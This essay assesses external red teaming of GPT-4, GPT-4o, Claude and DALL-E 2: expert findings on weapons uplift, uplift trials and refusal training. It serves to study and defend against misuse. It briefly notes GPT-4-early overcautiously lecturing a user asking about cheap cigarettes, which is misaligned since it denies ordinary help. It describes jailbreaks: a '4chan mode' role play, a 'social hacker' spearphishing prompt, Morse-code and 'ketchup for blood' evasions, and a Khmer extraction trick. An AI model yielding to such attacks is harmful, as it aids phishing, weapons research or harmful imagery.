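The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble later use, and that someone recognises each failure. Real exercises fall short on all three. A hundred variations on the insulting-term template are closer to one trial than to a hundred. Anthropic's reviewers often disagreed about whether the model had failed. Ganguli and colleagues also say they could not judge answers about building a bomb or making methamphetamine without knowledge of weapons and chemistry, and did not know whether their workers had that knowledge.

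Attackers cause a deeper problem, because they choose their prompts, while the rule of three treats uses of the model as random draws from a large pool. An attacker who finds a prompt that works can use it repeatedly and post it online for others. The failure rate that matters is then the rate for that prompt, which may be close to 100%.

In Anthropic's study, crowdworkers made 7,871 attacks on the models trained with human feedback. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, then found a kind of attack missing from the crowd's data. When they asked such a model to play a malevolent character, for instance by entering "4chan mode", named after a message board known for offensive posts, it produced harmful output. The rule of three would have put such failures at under 0.04% of conversations, yet anyone who knew the trick could cause one whenever they liked. The organisers of the red teaming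 event at DEF CON a year later listed role play among the most successful strategies.

A clean red-teaming result can greatly understate the risk from attackers. It may also overstate the risk in ordinary use, since the testers were trying to make the model fail and most users are not. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends treating red-teaming results as "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions".

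### What a small team of experts can show

OpenAI could reply that it never ran the kind of test this arithmetic describes. It called the expert work qualitative and said it was "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks". For exploration, one confirmed discovery is enough, however many prompts the tester needed.

Experts also know where to look. A nuclear specialist knows which steps are hard, which facts are already in textbooks and which plausible claims are wrong. Forty hours of her time could easily be more useful than all the crowdworkers' hours combined, because the crowd might never ask the right question and would not recognise the right answer. Some dangers appear only after a fair amount of work. One of OpenAI's testers connected GPT-4 to a set of chemistry tools, which nobody could have done in 50 minutes at a conference. Ganguli and colleagues, who relied on crowdworkers,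 suggested asking specialist organisations to test the areas those workers could not judge. The DEF CON organisers said that large-scale data helps identify systemic harms, as opposed to unlikely ones.

This reply is a good defence of what the experts found, but a much weaker one of their failure to find more. OpenAI reports, for instance, that its contracted cybersecurity experts found GPT-4 poor at building working attacks on software flaws. The system card doesn't give the number of experts who tried this or the time they spent, so readers cannot tell how hard anyone looked. The same is true of each field in which a handful of people looked and saw nothing alarming.

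The system card's modest wording also tends not to reach the public. CSET points out that people often hear a promise to "red-team this AI model for safety" as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards, when it describes an attempt to measure safety. A developer that wants to benefit from the modest wording has to use it in the launch announcement too.

Crowds and experts miss different things, so it makes sense to use both. Feffer and colleagues suggest this combination, and add that a crowd with more time and freedom would need specialists to judge its results.

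### Larger teams and more languages

By 2024 OpenAI had expanded its team of outside testers, and more than 100 people from 29 countries, who between them spoke 45 languages, tested GPT-4o. They worked in four phases from early March to late June. Ten people tried early versions in the first phase and 30 in the second, and the last two phases had 65 each. In the final phase they tested candidates for the finished model through the iPhone app, as a customer would. This largely removed the difference between the tested and released versions, which was among the clearest weaknesses of the GPT-4 exercise.

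The new figures do not show that the team tested in all 45 of the languages it speaks, and OpenAI does not say how many hours went into each. OpenAI grouped its results for the filter that checks whether the model is speaking in an approved voice into English and "Non-English". The filter caught every meaningful deviation in both groups, but OpenAI said the filter might cut off too many conversations in other languages. The system card gives neither the testers' hours nor their pay, so readers cannot repeat the calculation made for GPT-4 to see whether each tester had more time.

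Public events have also changed. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes DEF CON's 2024 event, where 495 hackers examined a single open model, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, instead of eight unlabelled ones. They earned cash for showing that the model's public documentation needed more detail about its purpose, capabilities or hazards. Rewarding argued findings rather than quick conversations is a sensible response to the incentive that spoiled some of Anthropic's data.

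In the spring of 2025, a month-long public challenge by the company Gray Swan (2025) and the British government's AI Security Institute collected 1.8 million attempts to elicit 44 specific harmful behaviours from 22 models. About 62,000 attempts, or 3.4%, succeeded, and an attacker needs only one success. The rule of three would have given a very tight bound on the success rate only if every attempt had failed.

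Singapore's government has addressed the language gap directly. Its media regulator, IMDA, ran its first red teaming challenge in November 2024 with Humane Intelligence, one of the groups behind the DEF CON challenge. The University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024) on the Singapore challenge describes existing red teaming as "mostly Western-focused". IMDA held a second challenge in 2026, and both focused on the languages and cultures of the Asia-Pacific region.

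Early observations from the second challenge include a comparison of the same kind of attack in English and in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. Testers needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to make a model reveal protected information in English, but in Khmer they succeeded at once by asking whether it knew any special words. IMDA (2026) suggests that, with less training data in Khmer, the model may not have treated "special words" and "protected information" as equivalent. This is one example, which the organisers presumably picked because it was striking, and it doesn't show how often such gaps occur. But a team that worked only in English could reasonably have reported, after an hour of testing, that the safeguard was fairly strong.

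## What the outside testers found

When testing has gaps, a clean result is hard to trust, but any hazard the testers do find is still real. The best evidence that the exercises of 2022 and 2023 were substantive is therefore what outsiders got the models to do. Three questions help in judging each finding: did the developer already know about it, did it take an outsider to find it, and could anyone else repeat the work? Feffer and colleagues include the last question in their question bank for planners.

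### Help with weapons research

OpenAI's most alarming finding about GPT-4 concerned research on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. Testers chose a set of questions and researched them with both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. OpenAI reported that using GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. It said the danger lay in information that is public but hard to find, which GPT-4 could gather and explain to a non-expert. The testers also noted that the model could critique a user's own plan for acquiring materials, a task that search engines leave to the user.

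The testers made the right comparison, but OpenAI published almost nothing about how they did it. It didn't report the number of questions, the number of people, the average time saved or how often GPT-4 was no faster. It also didn't report whether the same person used both tools on the same question, which could easily distort the result. A tester who had already spent four hours on a question with a search engine would know what a good answer looks like and recognise one from GPT-4 in minutes, so the model would seem faster than it would to a beginner. Starting with GPT-4 would give the search engine the advantage instead. A proper trial would assign the tools to different people at random.

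One of the testers was Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who studies how AI affects the risk of unintended conflict. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists interviewed her for *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (Gaulkin, 2023). Gaulkin writes that there was "no rigorous testing" of GPT-4's speed against other methods. This may refer only to Kahn's own work, which took about ten hours. If it refers to the whole exercise, the claim about hours saved is fairly informal.

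OpenAI acknowledged that many of the model's answers were too vague to use, proposed something impractical or contained errors that could set an attacker back. Longer answers had more mistakes, and requests for instructions with several steps were especially likely to produce vague or wrong ones. The model also repeated popular misconceptions about radioactivity. These weaknesses are somewhat at odds with the claim that the model saved hours without any loss of accuracy. Both can be true if GPT-4 did well on some questions and badly on others, but novices are the least able to tell which answers are bad. The exercise did not estimate how likely anyone was to misuse the model.

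OpenAI had recruited weapons experts because it already suspected a problem, but the extent of the help may have been new to it. According to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*, which relays a 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, OpenAI judged its models to be weak in biology and chemistry when it launched ChatGPT, and was not especially worried about dangerous users. Judging whether an answer was accurate required people who knew the field. Nobody else can repeat the comparison, because OpenAI kept the questions private and never released the early versions that the experts used.

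### A chemist adds tools

Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, told Murgia that GPT-4 had suggested a possible chemical weapon, which her article describes as an entirely new nerve agent. He had connected the model to outside sources, including scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it then found a place to make the compound.

OpenAI describes what is almost certainly the same work without naming the tester. In its published example, GPT-4 used the added tools to look for compounds that were similar to a cancer drug and available from a supplier. OpenAI warned that the same approach could find alternatives to dangerous compounds. The tester also ordered one of the proposed chemicals. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the package came to his home. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier knew he was an academic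 or had made a mistake. One order by one professor is weak evidence of what would happen if a stranger placed it, and OpenAI called for further investigation.

The two accounts are hard to reconcile on one point. OpenAI wrote in its section on weapons that testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances, whereas White reported a new nerve agent. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI was describing the model used on its own. White's "suggest" is also a weaker claim than OpenAI's "engineer". Neither account mentions a laboratory test of White's compound, so it remains unknown whether it would have worked.

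White's testing is probably the best case for outside expertise in the whole exercise. In an April paper, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023), including White, observed that language models struggle with chemistry and lack access to outside knowledge. A developer testing GPT-4 without added tools could have found it mediocre at chemistry and stopped there. White knew which specialist programs would make up for the model's weaknesses, and he had time to connect them. A University of Rochester article says he had been using early versions of GPT-4 since September 2022, about six months before its release.

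The idea of giving a language model tools was not new, and OpenAI cited earlier research on it. The new finding was how much difference the tools made in a dangerous field. The method is also partly reproducible. ChemCrow, a system introduced by Bran and colleagues, combines a language model with chemistry tools for purposes such as drug discovery, so other researchers could study how such a combination behaves. They could not check the nerve agent finding, and it would be hard to justify letting them.

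### Mixed results in cybersecurity

The cybersecurity experts found much less to worry about. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 had mixed results on phishing and failed to build working attacks, though it could explain some flaws in a program if the code was short enough. It was no better than existing tools at scouting a target or moving through a network, and worse at finding unknown flaws. It could save an attacker some time on dull work such as reading logs.

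This finding was useful, though undramatic. OpenAI learned that GPT-4 was not far ahead of earlier models at hacking, and that it helped mostly with writing and explanation. Outside testers were probably less essential here than in chemistry, since a software company can judge code more easily than it can judge nerve agents.

The finding that GPT-4 could spot security weaknesses in code is the easiest to repeat. OpenAI printed an example in which GPT-4-launch listed five weaknesses in a piece of code, and anyone with an account could have tried something similar. But the result may have gone out of date almost at once. GPT-4's usefulness was limited partly by how much text it could take in, and the final version, which outsiders did not test, could take in more.

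Kahn's remarks show how much a tester's impressions depend on what they expected. She told Murgia that when she looked at cyberattacks on military systems she "wasn't expecting it to be quite such a detailed how-to". When discussing the threat from weapons with Gaulkin, she said, "I didn't think it was that scary". The remarks concern different subjects and don't contradict each other, but someone who read only one would get a different idea of her findings from someone who read only the other.

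### Stereotypes and fabrication in Farsi

Roya Pakzad, who researches technology and human rights, tested GPT-4 in English and Farsi, the main language of Iran. She looked for bias about gender, race and religion, with particular attention to head coverings. She told Murgia that the model showed overt stereotypes about marginalised communities, even in its later versions. It also invented names, numbers and events more often in Farsi than in English. Boru Gollo, the tester in Nairobi, also got prejudiced answers when he asked about particular groups, and said that at one point the model "acted like a white person talking to me".

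OpenAI knew that its earlier models reproduced stereotypes, so this part of the testing mostly confirmed that GPT-4 still did. The finding about fabrication was more specific. OpenAI reported that in its own tests, GPT-4-launch scored 19 percentage points higher than its predecessor at avoiding false claims about the world, and 29 points higher at sticking to a text it had been given. It didn't break these figures down by language, so the average scores could have risen substantially even if people writing in Farsi saw little improvement.

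Pakzad's work needed somebody who could read Farsi and tell a real Iranian name or event from a plausible invented one. Such testing was still scarce two years later, when *Measuring Gender Bias in Language Models in Farsi* (Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues, 2025) described the language as largely underexplored in research on bias. OpenAI could have hired a Farsi speaker, but only if it had first thought to test in Farsi, and it would have had to do the same for every other language with this problem.

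Murgia's article gives no figures for Pakzad's comparison, so nobody can check its size. *PerHalluEval*, by Hosseini, Hosseini and colleagues, presents a benchmark of fabrication in Persian (another name for Farsi). Language models generated plausible false answers and summaries for it, and people checked them. The benchmark can't confirm what Pakzad saw in early versions of GPT-4, but anyone can use it to test a current model for the same problem.

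The testers' other result on languages was much more tentative. They found preliminary signs that GPT-4 could write text favouring autocratic governments in several languages. OpenAI said more testing was needed to learn whether the choice of language made any difference.

### Anthropic's work on biology

According to Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), the company spent more than 150 hours over six months with leading biosecurity experts, who learned to jailbreak its model and used it without the monitoring applied to the public version. In most areas the model rarely gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level, but in others it did so frequently. Anthropic concluded that models without safeguards could help a bad actor work faster than with the internet alone and do some tasks that would otherwise be impossible. It thought both effects were "likely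 small today" but growing fast, and worried that the risks could become real within two to three years. In response, it changed how it trained the model and added filters to the public version to block dangerous combinations of information.

Anthropic's effort in this one field was at least as large as the rough upper estimate for each field in the GPT-4 exercise. Anthropic and the experts also began with threat models, working out which information was dangerous, how it would have to fit together and how accurate it would need to be. But they had not yet compared the model with a search engine, which Anthropic listed as a very important future experiment, so its claim about speed rested on expert judgement. OpenAI had made that comparison but published hardly any details.

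Researchers had been discussing the biological risk for some time, so Anthropic was probably not surprised to find one. But it could hardly have known which areas the model was good at without specialists, and it withheld those details. Anthropic said it was sharing findings with governments and other laboratories, which may have allowed some checking in private, but the public has only its summary.

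### Whether the testers had to be outsiders

Feffer and colleagues criticise how companies use the term "red teaming", but they probably provide the best general evidence that it was more than a reputational exercise. In their six cases, red teaming caught harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to miss. Those methods included automatic scores for offensive language, ratings by human reviewers and sets of factual questions.

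The survey by Feffer and colleagues is much weaker evidence for *external* red teaming, because it does not separate what outsiders found from what employees found. Some of the six teams included both, and DeepMind tested its model Gopher largely with another language model. Feffer and colleagues leave open whether red teaming is most effective inside a company or outside it. Employees can find what outsiders miss. In 2022, Anthropic's staff discovered a role-play attack that 324 crowdworkers had overlooked.

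A direct comparison between human testers and an automated system came only in October 2026. Anthropic compared its automated red-teaming system with the outsiders who had entered that year's bug bounties, which offered rewards for getting past the filters that block help with biological weapons. Across eight questions and three generations of filter, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one to two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

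This result is impressive, and it challenges the view that outside testers are valuable simply because they are persistent. But Anthropic ran both sides of the contest, and the eight questions were fixed in advance. Testers therefore didn't have to discover new kinds of problems, which was the most important contribution outsiders made in 2022 and 2023. They had noticed, for example, that GPT-4 invents more in Farsi and that access to a chemical catalogue changes what a model can do.

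The outside testers' main contribution to these exercises seems to have been specialist knowledge. A company could in principle hire people who have it, but few software companies would keep a nuclear warhead specialist on staff in case a future model needed testing in that area. Independence is a separate benefit, and the findings provide little evidence about it, since an employee with White's training and the same tools could presumably have found the same compound.

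### Whether the information was already public

A sceptic can accept all of these findings and still think they matter little. Kahn told Gaulkin that the risk came mostly from malicious people who exist anyway, and that GPT-4 was "just another tool for them to use". John Burden, a researcher at Cambridge, doubted that research was the biggest obstacle to acquiring such weapons. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks pointed out that the model didn't seem to provide the scientific steps between getting the materials and having a weapon. OpenAI agreed that information was only one of the things needed. The one exchange it printed in its section on weapons only directs the user to a public database, and OpenAI noted that the information was already online and insufficient to recreate anything dangerous.

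The objection is particularly strong in chemistry. In his opinion piece *The Sarin shortcut*, Jogalekar (2025) argues that amateurs have left nerve agents alone because the ingredients are scarce and governments police them, not because the chemistry is too difficult. If so, a model that explains the chemistry doesn't remove the main obstacle. Jogalekar still worries about AI, which suggests he doesn't think the controls are enough.

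The usual reply is that "public" information ranges from the first search result to a table in a forgotten thesis. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, who sees a "pretty stark qualitative difference" between getting a synthesised answer and "trying and probably failing" to find the pieces. David Manheim, another researcher quoted in the article, argues that few people want to commit biological attacks. According to the article, those who do seldom have the skills, so a tool that supplies some of the skill might matter.

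How much it matters that a model saves would-be attackers a few hours depends on when they give up. Saving five hours of library research is trivial if a weapon takes a thousand hours of work, but if most people who consider making one lose interest after a fruitless afternoon, the need to spend those five hours could have been what stopped them. OpenAI's testers had no way to measure when people give up, and it is difficult to see how anyone could.

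The same argument was still going on in 2026. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, describes how a chatbot set out parts of a hypothetical attack, unasked, for David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tests chatbots for AI companies. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he said. The companies replied that the outputs reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. That may be true, but public availability doesn't fully answer Relman, because a search engine doesn't suggest the next step unprompted.

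### Controlled studies since

The testers of 2022 and 2023 could only estimate uplift, meaning how much better people do with a model than without it. Researchers have since tried to measure it, at first in small trials. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the human studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift done since 2023. They include two by Anthropic, a 2024 trial with 30 experts and a 2025 laboratory study with eight participants. Neither found significant uplift. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that novices using its latest model did somewhat better on weapons-related planning tasks than those without it, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

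Two much larger studies appeared in February 2026, and at first sight they contradict each other.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading models and others only the internet. The researchers report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of four tests, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

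The headline figure of 4.16 is probably not a plain ratio of average scores, because the largest improvement on any single test was about fourfold. The starting scores were also low. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that novices using models scored 28% on one test of practical virology, compared with 22% for experts. It reports that the latest models scored at least 55% working alone, so the novices' involvement lowered the models' scores.

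In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested in a real laboratory whether AI models help novices with biology tasks. They randomly assigned 153 people with little experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models with the filters for dangerous content removed. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted tasks that together resemble producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks.

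The trial had too few successes to detect a moderate effect. The confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Participants with models got further through most of the individual steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the range of plausible values included no benefit. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

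One way to reconcile the studies is that models supply knowledge, but laboratory work also takes practical skill. SecureBio and the research institute RAND reanalysed the participants' chats and concluded that this is only part of the explanation. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that the models of 2025 often gave wrong advice and that those of 2026 are more accurate. A companion article, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), warns against relying on novices' lack of skill for protection, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. SecureBio's staff study this threat for a living and may be inclined to take it seriously, but wrong advice is easier for developers to fix than novices' lack of skill.

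OpenAI's 2023 claim is reasonably consistent with these trials, mainly because it was modest. It concerned the time spent finding and understanding information, and Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit on roughly that kind of task, though with models two years newer. Nothing in the trials suggests that GPT-4 would have enabled a novice to turn an idea into a working weapon. If the 2025 models did not clearly raise the completion rate in a laboratory, GPT-4 very probably would not have either. Kahn's relative calm therefore looks justified for the model she tested. White's result is harder to assess because the larger trials are about biology.

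Anthropic forecast that the danger could become real in two to three years, which meant between July 2025 and July 2026. By the start of that period, the company had tightened its safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4, partly because its own trials had shown uplift, according to Zhang and colleagues. OpenAI and Google also added precautions in 2025, when, Hindustan Times reports, the companies could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons, a weaker claim than saying the models would do so. Still, after about 150 hours of conversation with a much less capable model, Anthropic's experts had identified the right risk to worry about and roughly when it would matter.

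## What developers changed in response

OpenAI says it reduced the risk in many of the areas its experts had identified in GPT-4 by changing the model, its policies and its enforcement, although "many risks still remain". It is much harder to establish how far the outside testers were responsible for those changes.

### From a tester's prompt to a refusal

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published with the system card, gives one example of a fix that it attributes to the experts. An expert wrote a prompt that introduced a new way to make a dangerous chemical at home with basic kitchen supplies, said that instructions in plain language would follow, and ended there. An early version of GPT-4 supplied the instructions. OpenAI then collected more data to teach the model to refuse such requests, and the version of 14 March 2023 declined.

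OpenAI hasn't published the full history of any one prompt, but its descriptions of the separate steps fit together fairly well.

The tester first writes down the prompt and the answer, usually with a category and a severity rating. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI's staff then work out whether an existing policy covers the example and whether the answer breaks it. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change what they want the model to do. The company can drop a finding at this stage if it considers the answer acceptable, even if the tester thought it dangerous.

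If the finding holds up, developers add the prompt to a training set. OpenAI says that the "main dataset" came from requests that users had typed into its products and agreed to share. Software and human reviewers sorted these by type of content. OpenAI then added prompts from the testers, new prompts written by language models, and prompts from existing collections. It doesn't give the proportions, but the testers' share was probably small.

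GPT-4 then answers the prompt, and another copy of GPT-4 grades the answer. The grader is given the answer, a written rubric and sometimes the prompt. In OpenAI's simplified example, it classifies the answer as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, forbidden content or a harmless answer. A longer rubric in the system card has eighteen options, the first of which is an apology that gives no reasons, doesn't mention OpenAI's policies and avoids the word "we". The grader supplements an older method in which people rank answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. OpenAI found that this method alone left the model brittle, partly because its instructions to the people ranking answers had gaps.

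OpenAI used the grade to reward the model for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing requests it knew to be safe. Without the second rule, a model could earn the full reward by refusing everything, and GPT-4-early was already overcautious at times. When someone asked where to find cheap cigarettes, it lectured them about illegal and harmful products, while a later version suggested petrol stations and duty-free shops. OpenAI also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into permitted ones that were as similar as possible, and checked that GPT-4 did not refuse those.

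Finally, OpenAI tests the model again, using people and automated tests that measure how often it produces forbidden content. OpenAI says the experts helped it decide which automated tests to build. It can also turn the experts' prompts into tests. Testers of DALL-E 3, its October 2023 image generator, found gaps involving misleading, sexual and self-harm images. OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts like theirs, then used a classifier to check that the system refused or reworded them. Such tests can catch the same problems in later models.

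The grading step seems to work. According to The Decoder's *Rule-based rewards*, OpenAI later found that models trained with such rubrics were about as safe as models trained with human feedback, and refused fewer harmless requests. The method is harder to apply to subjective tasks, where nobody can write clear rules.

### Findings that refusals could not fix

Refusal training suits visibly harmful requests, but many of the testers' findings did not involve such requests. Asking in Farsi for a list of Iranian historians is harmless, and refusing to answer would not solve the problem if GPT-4 makes up half the names. Refusal is also a poor remedy for stereotypes, which turn up in answers to innocent questions. OpenAI concedes that refusals and filtered training data cannot effectively fix problems such as a model performing worse for some people than for others.

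OpenAI dealt with fabrication separately and doesn't credit the testers for that work. To reduce false claims about the world, it used ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as wrong. To keep the model faithful to a text it had been given, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate training data. GPT-4 answered a prompt, listed anything it had invented, then rewrote the answer without the inventions and checked the result, up to five times. OpenAI then trained on pairs of original and corrected answers. This second method relies on GPT-4 to detect its own mistakes, so it may help least in languages where GPT-4 is least accurate.

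Andrew White's work with chemistry tools also shows a limit of refusal training. A model can learn to refuse a request for a nerve agent, but it can't sensibly refuse to find compounds similar to a known drug or check whether a supplier stocks them, because legitimate chemists ask for these things all the time. Murgia wrote that the testers' alarming findings allowed OpenAI "to ensure such results would not appear" in the public version. OpenAI itself claimed only that its changes made bad behaviour harder to elicit. It said that "doing so is still possible" and that the underlying abilities remain latent in the model after safety training.

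OpenAI also relied on measures outside the model. It trained classifiers to spot new kinds of misuse in its traffic, and it warned, suspended or banned users who kept sending forbidden requests. These measures could in principle catch someone whose requests look innocent one at a time, but OpenAI gives no figures on how often they did.

### The headline numbers

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and followed company policy 29% more often when handling sensitive requests, such as those about medicine or self-harm. OpenAI also tested both models on RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of 100,000 sentence fragments from the web. GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

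A ninefold drop in toxic output benefits users. But these figures all compare GPT-4 with a different model, and none compares GPT-4-launch with GPT-4-early. They combine the effects of a more capable model, better training methods, more user data, and the work of both OpenAI's staff and the outside testers.

The 82% reduction is relative to GPT-3.5, which already had some safeguards, so it may understate the combined effect of the mitigations. GPT-4-early would tell people how to make bombs, and the reduction from that version to GPT-4-launch could be larger. OpenAI says only that its methods made GPT-4 safer than versions without them. It very probably had figures comparing the two GPT-4 versions, because it built its automated tests partly to compare versions during training.

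OpenAI published one before-and-after comparison, using TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. The share of correct answers rose from about 30% for an earlier version to about 60%. But this comparison was for OpenAI's work on fabrication, which used new training data from users and from GPT-4 itself.

RealToxicityPrompts measures whether a model produces toxic language when it continues ordinary web text, which has very little to do with the hazards that nuclear and chemistry experts were looking for. The tests for disallowed content concentrated on areas that OpenAI considered high-risk and was already trying to improve. That is a sensible way to monitor progress, but it makes the 82% figure a poor guide to hazards that OpenAI hadn't thought of.

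OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from 2025, still compares the new model's handling of disallowed content with that of two earlier products, GPT-4o and o1. Customers need this comparison to choose between products, but judging the red teaming requires one that shows what the testing changed.

### How to isolate the testers' effect

OpenAI's published 82% reduction in answers to forbidden requests from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 does not show how much outside testers contributed. In an invented example, GPT-3.5 answers 50 of 1,000 forbidden requests and GPT-4 answers 9. If a version of GPT-4 trained without anything OpenAI learned from outsiders answered 10, the testers' work prevented one bad answer per thousand requests, but if that version answered 45, their work prevented 36. The published reduction would be 82% in both cases because it compares only GPT-3.5 with the released GPT-4.

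To find out which is closer to the truth, OpenAI could give two copies of an early version of GPT-4 the same safety training, but include the testers' findings in only one copy's training data. The other copy's training would also have to exclude everything derived from those findings, such as rubric lines that staff added because of them and variations that a language model wrote on the testers' prompts.

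Both copies would then face the same three sets of prompts:

- Prompts from the testers that OpenAI had kept out of both training sets, since a model will naturally do well on prompts it has trained on.
- New attacks by people who don't know which copy they are attacking.
- Harmless requests, to check that the copy with the testers' findings hasn't become safer simply by refusing more of everything.

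Training a third copy on an equal number of prompts written by OpenAI's own staff would help separate the value of outsiders from the value of extra data.

The comparison would require repeating only the last stage of GPT-4's training. OpenAI has run a similar comparison to evaluate its rubrics. It could run this one after the launch, since it could fairly object that its staff have more important work in the weeks before than determining who deserves the credit.

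A comparison that removed only the testers' own prompts would probably understate their contribution. OpenAI says that experts also influenced which tests it built and which mitigations it judged most effective, and their findings may have prompted changes to policy or monitoring. If a nuclear specialist persuaded the company to forbid a new category of request, and staff then wrote all the training prompts for it, the comparison would not measure her contribution.

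### Safer answers, and a prompt that kept working

Without such an experiment, the best evidence about GPT-4 comes from people who used several versions of it. Lauren Kahn and other security testers told Murgia that its answers became considerably safer over the months of testing. Maarten Sap, who studies toxic language at Carnegie Mellon University, said OpenAI had done "a pretty darn good job" of removing overt toxicity. Sap, who is queer, tried hard to get the model to talk him into conversion therapy. It resisted even when he claimed to be religious or from the American South.

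These testers had seen the earlier versions, so their testimony is good evidence that the mitigations worked to some extent. It is much weaker evidence of whose findings were responsible. It may also overstate the improvement, because testers who retry old prompts are checking for problems OpenAI already knows about. A model can learn to refuse a familiar request but still grant it in an unfamiliar form. After the release, OpenAI added a paragraph to the system card crediting Shane Jones, a software engineer, as the first to point out publicly that GPT-4 sometimes accepted image requests in Morse code that it refused in English.

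Nathan Labenz, one of the GPT-4 testers, reports a more basic failure, in which the model kept granting the original request. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, an essay from November 2023, he writes that he tested GPT-4 for 80 hours a week over two months in 2022 and told OpenAI everything he saw. In one prompt, he got the model to carry out spearphishing by telling it that it was a "social hacker" and would go to jail if the target realised this. According to Labenz, the prompt worked on every version of GPT-4 until GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had introduced earlier that November. GPT-4 Turbo refused it but still carried out spearphishing when given a subtler prompt, which required no special jailbreaking technique.

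If this is right, it is quite damaging. OpenAI had told Murgia that it trained GPT-4 to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests before the launch. Labenz's prompt should have been an easy case, since its criminal purpose was explicit and a tester had supplied it months in advance. Its mention of jail also makes it hard to mistake for a company's training exercise. Perhaps the prompt never reached the training set, or the training didn't work on this kind of role play. Labenz believes that OpenAI could have fixed the problem with modest effort and did not make it a priority, though he says he can imagine a decent argument for that choice.

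The claim rests on his word, and he had some reason to resent OpenAI, which had removed him from the team. But he is generous to the company overall in the essay, and he quoted enough of the prompt for readers to try something similar at the time. He also credits OpenAI with progress. Late in his testing, OpenAI supplied a version that it expected to refuse every unsafe category of request, but this version failed when he asked how to kill as many people as possible. A few weeks later, the controls on the newly released ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, were far more effective than anything he had seen as a tester.

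Labenz's account is therefore compatible with what Kahn and Sap observed. GPT-4 could become much safer on average while a particular vulnerability remained for a year. A company could easily check for such vulnerabilities by rerunning every harmful prompt its testers have reported on each new version and publishing the number that still work. OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4 don't include such a tally.

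### DALL-E 2 and the advice about faces

The testers' influence is easier to see with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator from April 2022. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in February 2022. One of their main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users. OpenAI agreed, and it initially let only about 400 people use the system, for non-commercial purposes. They were staff, board members, and academics and artists OpenAI had picked.

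Ahmad and colleagues report that the testers also got around the ban on sexual images by using visual synonyms, descriptions of something that looks like the forbidden thing. For example, someone who isn't allowed to ask for blood might ask for ketchup. OpenAI strengthened its defences before deploying the system. This is among the simplest fixes in these exercises to trace from a tester's discovery to a change before release.

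OpenAI took less of the testers' advice about faces. Early tests by the red team and OpenAI showed that DALL-E 2 drew white men by default, sexualised women and reinforced racial stereotypes, according to Machine Learning Times' *DALL-E 2 Creates Incredible Images—and Biased Ones You Don’t See* (2022), which reprints the start of a Wired article. Wired spoke to roughly half of the outside testers. A number of them had recommended releasing the system without the ability to generate faces, according to Screenshot's *AI art generator DALL·E mini is spewing awfully racist images*, which relays Wired's reporting.

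According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the company began rejecting uploaded images with realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures during the preview. Its product page, *DALL·E 2*, adds that it took steps to prevent photorealistic images of any real person's face. These rules help prevent faked photographs of politicians, but they don't address the bias testers had found in images of imaginary people, such as the model's tendency to depict lawyers as white men.

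OpenAI addressed the bias separately. When a prompt described a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter", the system was now meant to show a more varied set of people. OpenAI reported that users were twelve times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. Like the 82% for GPT-4, this figure gives no baseline, so it could describe a rise from 2% to 24% or from 8% to 96%. OpenAI changed the surrounding system and left the model's own associations alone. *No quick fix*, an article reposted by America's Black Holocaust Museum, includes the criticism that this was a superficial remedy for a systemic problem.

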